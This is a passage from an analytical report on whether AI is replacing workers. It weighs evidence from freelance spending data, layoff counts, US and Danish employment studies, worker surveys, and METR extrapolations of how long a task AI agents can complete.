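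Stevens, who works at the expense-management company Ramp, studied businesses that buy freelance work. Ramp handles card payments and bills for thousands of US businesses. The study follows their spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It includes only businesses that used the marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, and the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

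These trends could have separate causes, so Stevens grouped businesses by how much of their spending had gone to freelancers before ChatGPT, expecting those with the most to save to switch fastest. By late 2025, the group that had depended most on freelancers had cut the marketplaces' share of its spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points, both relative to the group that had depended on them least. Stevens concludes that the most dependent businesses spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. In the next group, the figure was $0.30.

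The exact figure for the first ratio is unreliable. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, not three. The paper's own summary reports a 20- to 25-fold saving, which fits four or five cents, while three cents would mean a 33-fold saving. Even $0.30 would be a large saving.

A deeper problem with the comparison between groups is that the top group consists of businesses that spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers in one particular quarter. That is unusual, and many of them would have moved back towards normal spending without AI. Stevens reports a sign of this. The same group spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so its spending was already falling before ChatGPT. He replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

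Less spending on freelancers and more on AI also doesn't prove that AI took over the freelancers' work. A business may have hired an employee or an agency instead. Across the sample, AI's share of spending grew about six times as much as the freelancers' share shrank, so most of the AI money must have come from somewhere else. The study also omits Google's and Microsoft's AI products and the cost of engineers who set the tools up, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. Unlike the earlier research, though, it shows that the businesses that stopped paying freelancers were often the same ones that started paying for AI.

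### Layoffs "attributed to AI"

The most quoted numbers on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Every month it counts the job cuts employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a November total of 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same data. That brought the total for AI since January to 142,393.

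The monthly totals vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May gives the record, 38,579. The figures for the rest of the year are differences between the firm's running totals.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 12,284 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 38,579 | 40% |
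| June and July | 24,999 | 12,500 | 32% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,896 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly swings probably come from a few large employers and when they chose to announce their plans. AI did not become much worse at office work in August and then recover in November, and GPT-6 Astra launched during the quiet months. In November, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't distinguish between cuts scheduled soon and those further off.

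The count also records employers' stated reasons, not an outsider's findings, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. An employer who says "AI" may mean at least three things: agents already do the work, managers expect agents to do it in a year or two, or the company needs the money for AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that some technology firms are moving spending from labour to AI. In the same article, Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says that even if AI isn't replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is." A worker laid off so the employer can buy more chips has in a sense lost the job because of AI, but no agent has replaced that worker.

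Employers have a motive to attribute job cuts to AI rather than weak sales, because it makes them look modern and efficient instead of troubled. Investors have rewarded announcements about AI quite uncritically. Shares in Allbirds, a sneaker maker, rose by about 600% when it announced a move from footwear to AI. Leggett wondered whether Klarna's claims were related to its stock market listing in September 2025. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. The article adds that a plan looks like ordinary cost cutting if it does not specify the work that AI will change.

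But the count also misses a lot of substitution. It probably leaves out Klarna's reduced need for outsourced agents and the positions Klarna left unfilled. It also leaves out freelancers who lose clients, because nobody announces those losses. Some employers may avoid mentioning AI because customers and staff dislike hearing about it. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than the count.

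The change in who cites AI may be more informative than the totals. Technology companies dominated in the spring. In November, Challenger said that AI was "back in a big way" and that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it too, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These companies have less to gain from appearing to lead in AI, though they also benefit from a rising share price.

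Other organisations build on the count without fixing these problems. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), announces a tool that estimates lost wages in each US state by combining job cuts attributed to AI with average salaries. CAIS acknowledges that the tool leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. Its estimates also carry over every exaggeration in employers' stated reasons for the cuts.

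### Why people stay where agents do well

Some customers want to speak to a person, and a company can lose them by refusing. Siemiatkowski said in 2024, and again when Klarna began recruiting, that customers should always be able to speak to a human. Offering that option reduces the savings by more than the share of customers who use it, because staff have to be available at busy times and in every language. Klarna is using freelancers to try to pay for those staff only when customers need them.

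Law and liability keep people in other roles. A company often needs a licensed person to sign an audit, a prescription or a building plan, and the signature matters because the signer can lose their licence. If AI prepares everything the accountant signs, the firm needs fewer junior staff and perhaps fewer accountants, but it still needs an accountant to sign.

Security rules can prevent employers from using the best agents. *Human Resources Director* reports that many companies forbid staff to put company data into outside models and limit them to approved tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot. These tools may perform well below the strongest models' benchmark scores.

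One large company that Andy Challenger describes built an AI system on its employee handbook and data about each worker's benefits. The system answers staff questions, and the personnel department spends the time saved on longer conversations about careers. This works because somebody had already written the handbook, but much of what employees know is not written down. Leggett criticizes Klarna for losing service representatives with institutional knowledge that a chatbot could not pick up from old answers. CX Dive says Klarna laid these people off, which conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement that they worked for suppliers. Klarna could lose the knowledge either way, perhaps more easily if it belonged to a contractor's staff.

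Reorganising is expensive too, and it often fails. Fortune cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, who reported that one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return and only 16% had been extended across the whole company. The survey dates from early 2025, when the tools were weaker. Magrini attributes the failures less to the models than to how companies choose projects. She thinks they begin by asking what they can automate, when they should start from a business problem and measure whether AI solves it better than the existing process.

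Finally, the strongest models can cost more than the worker. This hardly matters for Klarna's short customer chats, but it matters a great deal for long projects. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per attempt and succeeded 15.8% of the time. If it had used the whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, whereas the median freelancer charged $200. Newer models succeed more often and prices tend to fall, so this barrier is probably the least durable. Still, it explains why an employer might keep a person on work that an agent can sometimes do.

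### Is risk a tighter limit than capability?

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* argues that the harm a failure could cause limits the replacement of workers more than AI's abilities do. It breaks 923 US occupations into 2,087 small work activities. Four language models rated each activity from 0 to 3 for whether AI could do it, and from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure could cause. A formula turns the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A low-risk activity that AI can do fully scores 1. If a failure could lead to legal action, the score cannot exceed 0.3, and if it could kill someone or bankrupt the company, the score is 0.

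Each task then gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, which is treated as a bottleneck, so a task with four activities at 1 and one at 0 scores 0. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 occupations (4.4%) score 0.6 or more, and data scientists score highest, at 0.71. Just over half score below 0.3.

This is a reasonable way to describe the argument, but not a test of it. The limits of 0.3 and 0 are assumptions, so the result that risky work resists automation is built into the formula. The ranking of occupations hardly changes under the paper's more permissive and stricter formulas, but the scores do. This supports the order of the list but gives no reason to trust the figure of 4.4%.

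The two ratings also overlap, because the models had to give the lowest capability rating to activities that need "critical moral and legal final decisions". Those decisions are matters of risk, so some activities lose points twice. An activity that AI can do only with plugins, such as web search, cannot score above 0.7 even if it is harmless, although today's agents routinely use such tools. The ratings came from small 2024 models, which are an odd choice for assessing what AI can do in 2026.

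The paper has some evidence about attitudes. A panel of 31 experts rated 100 of the activities. On those where the models disagreed most about the danger, the average risk rating was 2.51 from the models, 2.69 from technology experts, and 2.86 from experts in law, personnel and management. People who would be held responsible for a failure may well be more cautious, although people and models may use the five-point scale differently.

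A larger problem is that risk depends on capability. If an agent makes a $5,000 mistake once in 100 cases, the expected loss is $50 per case. At one in 10,000, it is 50 cents, which may be less than the cost of a person's mistakes. A fixed limit doesn't reflect this improvement. The paper defends its limits by arguing that current AI only fits statistical patterns and lacks causal reasoning, and it expects risky jobs to lose their protection if that changes. That would make capability the actual limit, at least in roles that the law doesn't require a person to fill.

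The company cases fit a weaker version of the claim. Employers replaced people first where one bad answer does little harm, as in a support chat, or where tests catch many errors, as in a code rewrite. But Klarna's assistant was also limited by its ability, since it struggled with complicated questions.

### Slow spread, or a fast one through existing roles

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors,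 which took decades. On this view, Klarna's adjustments and Procter & Gamble's 2030 target are roughly what one should expect, and a better model would not speed up either company much.

The opposing view is that employers would need to redesign work less for agents than for any earlier machine. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would take over an existing role without the employer having to change the process. He also expects companies to still be struggling to fit weaker AI into their work when such agents arrive, and thinks the effect could then come quite suddenly.

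Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to the electric motor is a good objection to this. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they were redesigned around it, and a drop-in agent is a similar swap. But the objection is about productivity, and an employer can save a salary without redesigning the company. If the agent does the same work for less, including the cost of checking it, replacing the worker saves money even if nothing else improves.

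So far, AI has taken over work quickly where requests and results already passed through a simple channel it could use. Klarna's customers were typing into a chat window before the assistant existed, and the company could spend less on its suppliers' human agents without dismissing anyone. Freelance clients were already sending a brief and getting back a file. In both cases the change took months or a few years, much faster than electrification. The accounts clerk's job has no such channel. An AI agent could take it over quickly only if the employer gave it access to the bank account, found out what the clerk knows, and decided who would answer for a wrong payment. A more capable model can help more with finding out what the clerk knows than with the other two.

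## Do employment statistics show substitution?

Employment statistics show no sign that AI has replaced workers across the economy. But in the United States, large employers have fewer people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI than they did in 2022, and more in other occupations. This difference comes mostly from hiring. AI may well explain part of it, but nobody has shown how much.

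### What to look for

If AI substitutes for labour, employers should buy fewer hours in exposed occupations, and perhaps pay less for them, while output holds steady or grows. Payroll records alone can't distinguish this from a fall in demand. An accounts office that goes from five clerks to three looks the same in those records whether it still processes as many invoices as before or cut the jobs because sales collapsed.

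| Explanation | Output | Jobs that shrink | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Holds or grows | Those whose tasks AI does, at employers that use it | Starts with adoption and continues as AI improves |
| Slump | Falls | Jobs in most occupations | Ends with the recovery |
| Higher interest rates | Falls where customers or firms borrow heavily | Construction, for example | Follows the rise that began in March 2022 |
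| Correction after over-hiring | Holds | Those that grew fastest in the pandemic | Ends once staffing is back to normal |

A correction for overhiring is the easiest of these to mistake for job losses caused by AI. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 can let some go without producing less, and many of them will be in occupations exposed to AI. ChatGPT also launched in November 2022, only eight months after US interest rates started to rise. None of the main studies measures the output of exposed occupations, so they have to rely on who lost work and when.

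The US job market in late 2026 does not fit a general slump. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government raised its figures for the previous two months by a combined 84,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that AI did not cause a wave of layoffs either. Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which employers recruit and dismiss few people, to last another year. Such a market is hard on young people, whatever its cause, because they need to find jobs.

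### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear link between the arrival of AI and changes in the mix of occupations.

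Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains the method behind the same researchers' first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The report compared how fast the occupational mix changed in that period with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's launch, but the change had sped up before the launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. According to the article, the method could miss small effects on employment but would detect very large ones.

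### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that substitution is happening on a small scale. The August update uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups using the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

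Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

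By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The study's first version gave a headline figure of 13%, but that estimate adjusted for events at each firm, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates how much the shortfall has grown.

Even a gap this large barely changes economy-wide figures. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire gap, it would have removed only about 1% of the sample's jobs.

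The difference in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations comes from hiring, not from employers pushing young workers out faster than before. The rate at which young workers leave has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This pattern fits companies such as Klarna that shrank by leaving positions unfilled.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user delegates a task to the AI or collaborates with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with a fall of about 10% in an occupation's employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. The association weakened with age. Collaboration was associated with no such decline, and with slightly higher employment among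 workers over 40. The fall for young workers in exposed jobs was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this combination.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for differences between them. This table uses firms they could follow from 2018.

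| Adjustment | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed relative to least |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0, which could be chance |

Interest rates make almost no difference because the occupations that higher rates hurt most, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

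Adjusting for education halves the gap, and there are two possible explanations. The pandemic may have disrupted graduates' education, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, the adjusted figure is better. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The first explanation is less likely to be the whole story, because in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

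Over-hiring explains part of the history. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then returned to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. A simple correction should have ended there, but relative employment has since fallen another 17 points. However, the decline averaged about five points a year both before and after the launch. AI chatbots can't have caused the earlier decline, and whatever caused it may have continued after the launch.

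The gap is also much smaller in national data. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP sample is 13.2 points. The two sources have similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

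The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, so some young people may have found work at small firms outside it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The 19% figure describes office jobs at larger firms more reliably than it describes young Americans in general.

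### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Comparing employers that use AI with similar ones that don't would be more convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because the ADP records don't reveal firms' identities, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did it for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how adopters and non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT's launch.

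Chatbots had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The results were no different for daily users or for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change relative to hours at workplaces that didn't.

In Denmark, early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than other workplaces did. The data rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the overall share.

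Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, and some had entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. This is augmentation, and it has little effect on recorded pay and hours.

The study is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024 but much weaker evidence about agents, because encouraging staff to use ChatGPT is very different from letting an agent pay suppliers. The comparison could also miss some of AI's effect on hiring. A firm that freezes recruitment because its managers expect AI to do the work in two years counts as a non-adopter, which makes adopters look better. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such freezes as a possible cause of the wider decline.

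### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from exposure scores. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises these scores for ignoring whether employers adopt AI, and the Yale researchers found little correlation between the scores and use of Claude. An exposed occupation may therefore contain many people whose employers hardly use AI. Exposed occupations also differ from others in pay, education and whether people can work from home.

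Pooling workers of all ages also hides a change confined to people under 26. The US economic research group EIG (2025) found that unemployment was rising faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. This does not contradict the payroll study, because the exposed group includes many experienced graduates, who are rarely unemployed.

Studies of new graduates reach different results partly because they measure different things. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects have initial employment five percentage points lower and initial earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment from June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. It finds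 no unusual rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching.

Both can be true, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a café is employed and may show up in the first study only as someone with low earnings. Fairlie and Wu also pooled graduates of every subject for their main result, which dilutes any effect limited to a few subjects. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they had to consider remote work, and found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 rose more in occupations where people can work from home.

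Studies agree less about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by exposure, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, report the reverse pattern, in which real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high Claude use and employment did not change. The largest fall was among service workers, but coding dominates Claude's use, so something besides AI was probably holding down their pay. The period studied also matters, because the small net effects that Hampole and colleagues found come mostly from older kinds of AI.

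### One in five workers has handed a task to AI

Surveys can detect substitution too small to show up in payroll records. In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7%.

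This is substitution of tasks and does not prove that anyone lost a job. A colleague who no longer gets one manager's spreadsheets may have 20 other tasks, or may have been working late to finish the spreadsheets. If AI took one hour a week from a coworker for each of those respondents, that would be half a percent of all working hours, assuming a 40-hour week. A contractor is more likely to lose income, as the Ramp study of freelance spending suggests, but the headline figure combines contractors with coworkers.

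The survey could also miss job losses because it included only employed people. Someone whose employer replaced them with AI in May and who was still looking for work in July could not take part.

AI more often helped with a task than took it over. Even among workers who design software, only 10% said AI does all or nearly all of that task. Workers used about two-thirds of AI outputs with minor or no edits, but roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. AI may have slowed people down, or they may have used it to do more.

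### Workers who leave when the tasks change

An occupation can keep its size and average pay while some of the people in it do badly. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model what happens when AI automates one part of a job and workers spend the freed time on the rest. They sorted about 19,000 occupational tasks into 38 groups and used a long-running US survey of workers' careers to estimate how skilled people are at each group of tasks.

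In this projection, office workers who are best at processing information lose their advantage, leave for other occupations and earn less. Those who are better with customers or at coordinating colleagues stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who enter the occupation because it no longer requires the skill that AI has replaced. For example, if two accounts clerks earn the same salary, the fast and accurate one might have to leave, while the one suppliers like gets a raise. Average pay in the occupation can then rise, partly because different people are in it.

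This projection assumes that the price of each occupation's output stays the same. The Danish records support the optimistic part. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People whose careers were already advancing may have been more eager to try chatbots, although users did not switch occupations more often than others before ChatGPT.

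There is little evidence yet of losses for workers. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their survey sample from people working in exposed occupations in 2024, so it captures people who moved into those occupations better than people who left them. They therefore also tracked everyone who had worked at the same workplaces before ChatGPT was released, including those who later left. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use did not lose hours or switch occupation more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

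### Unable to do the job, or too early to tell

Small effects on total employment might mean that AI agents cannot yet do whole jobs. In that case, they save some hours on particular tasks, and workers spend those hours on other work, as in Denmark. Alternatively, agents may already be able to replace many workers, but the statistics lag because employers start by hiring fewer people. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring, with no rise in unemployment.

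Reduced hiring shrinks an occupation slowly. If 15% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers replace two-thirds of them, the occupation shrinks by 5% a year without any dismissals. After three years it is 14% smaller. Fewer people are leaving their jobs in the current market, so the decline would be slower. Managers may also protect existing staff. Lichtenberg reports that sceptics think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

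Hiring can fall even if no agent can do a whole job. If AI saves each clerk in an accounts office some time, the manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled. The gap for young workers could therefore come from such time savings or from agents replacing whole workers. Agents' poor results in whole roles make time savings the more plausible explanation up to mid-2026. The ADP data end in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they cannot show how employers have used either model.

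Better data could distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers would need to know how much work agents do at each firm, how many hours its employees and contractors work, how much it produces, and whom it hires. If agents can do whole jobs and the statistics are merely late, the firms that use agents most should stop replacing workers who leave, without producing less, well before total employment changes. If agents can only do tasks, those firms should keep replacing most workers who leave and give the replacements different work. Denmark is probably closest to having such data, since its employment records are monthly and another survey could ask about agents. It would also need up-to-date figures on firms' output, which Humlum and Vestergaard had only until 2022.

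A year of strong hiring would help show whether the business cycle caused the gap. If young people in exposed occupations recovered along with their peers, the weak job market was probably the main cause. If the gap kept widening, AI would be a more likely cause, but so would other lasting changes such as remote work. The gap will spread to workers in their late twenties in any case, as people who weren't hired at 23 get older. Hiring rates for experienced workers would therefore be a better sign than that spread, because they would show whether employers had also stopped recruiting people who already knew the job.

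## How fast could agents go from tasks to whole jobs?

If recent trends hold, AI agents will succeed about half the time at month-long software tasks by August 2027, and at year-long ones by autumn 2028. These dates come from extending measurements by METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer trials, and we can't infer from them when agents could take over jobs. Forecasts of AI that can do all office work range from 2027 to around 2050, and different definitions explain only part of that gap.

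### Timing people, then testing agents

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. To measure task length, METR pays people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

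If a person needs time t for a task, h is the agent's time horizon and p is its chance of success, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log10(h / t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 1.9. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 13% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

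A two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, not by how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than a person when they succeed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that horizons doubled about every seven months across 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. After that, METR struggled to produce long enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the best models could soon do most of the larger set too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

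### The November 2026 update

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

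Models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but they remain weaker there. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though Newsroom America also quotes a more favourable grade from METR, which rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's own wording is the better guide, and by that wording, the work is close to acceptable and improving.

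Judgement is hard to measure partly because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends in this kind of work will remain hard to establish. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to tasks that can be checked, and nobody has a comparable figure for judgement.

Progress has also been hard to predict a year ahead. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours was close to it. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, however.

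### From 27 hours to a month and a year

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about nine months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. Both would take longer if progress slowed to the older rate.

| Doubling time from November 2026 | 160-hour tasks at 50% success | 2,000-hour tasks at 50% success |
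|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | July 2030 |

The doubling time seems to describe the past fairly reliably. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even though some people failed the tasks and METR had to estimate times for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different benchmark and AI estimates of human times, and finds a doubling time of about five months.

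The horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's choices in the analysis also affect them. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

These errors affect the extrapolation less than a wrong doubling time would. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, the dates in the table move 1.2 doubling times later, or about four months on the fast trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong.

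The biggest uncertainty is whether the trend will keep its shape. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's earlier data. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. We don't know whether the range from a day to a year includes another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

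### A month-long task and a month at work

A job is usually not one long task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Yet people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

By this definition, the accounts clerk's month is mostly hundreds of tasks that each take a few minutes. Agents have long been able to do tasks of that length, so task length doesn't explain why they can't yet do the clerk's job. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The clerk has some work like this, such as a supplier dispute that lasts for weeks, but a longer horizon on software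 tasks is only indirect evidence that an agent could handle it.

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate either. If the success rates of the best current models fall as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about five hours at 80% and six minutes at 99%. The models would then reach month-long tasks at 99% success in early 2030 rather than August 2027. This is only a rough illustration. METR (2026) warns that its curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one, and 99% is much further from the data.

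METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, so they were more like new hires or freelancers than experienced employees. Someone who works on a system every day might do a 27-hour task in much less time. METR cites these differences as reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

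Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in other fields, but much shorter horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At the current pace, though, even a large gap in horizon length means a fairly short delay. Work with a horizon a hundred times shorter that grows equally fast is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years.

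Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work is large. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

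Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from a general index of model ability. It is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50% success. The reconstruction also uses the best models available anywhere. When Naam compared like with like, the gaps shrank to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, which are still very large.

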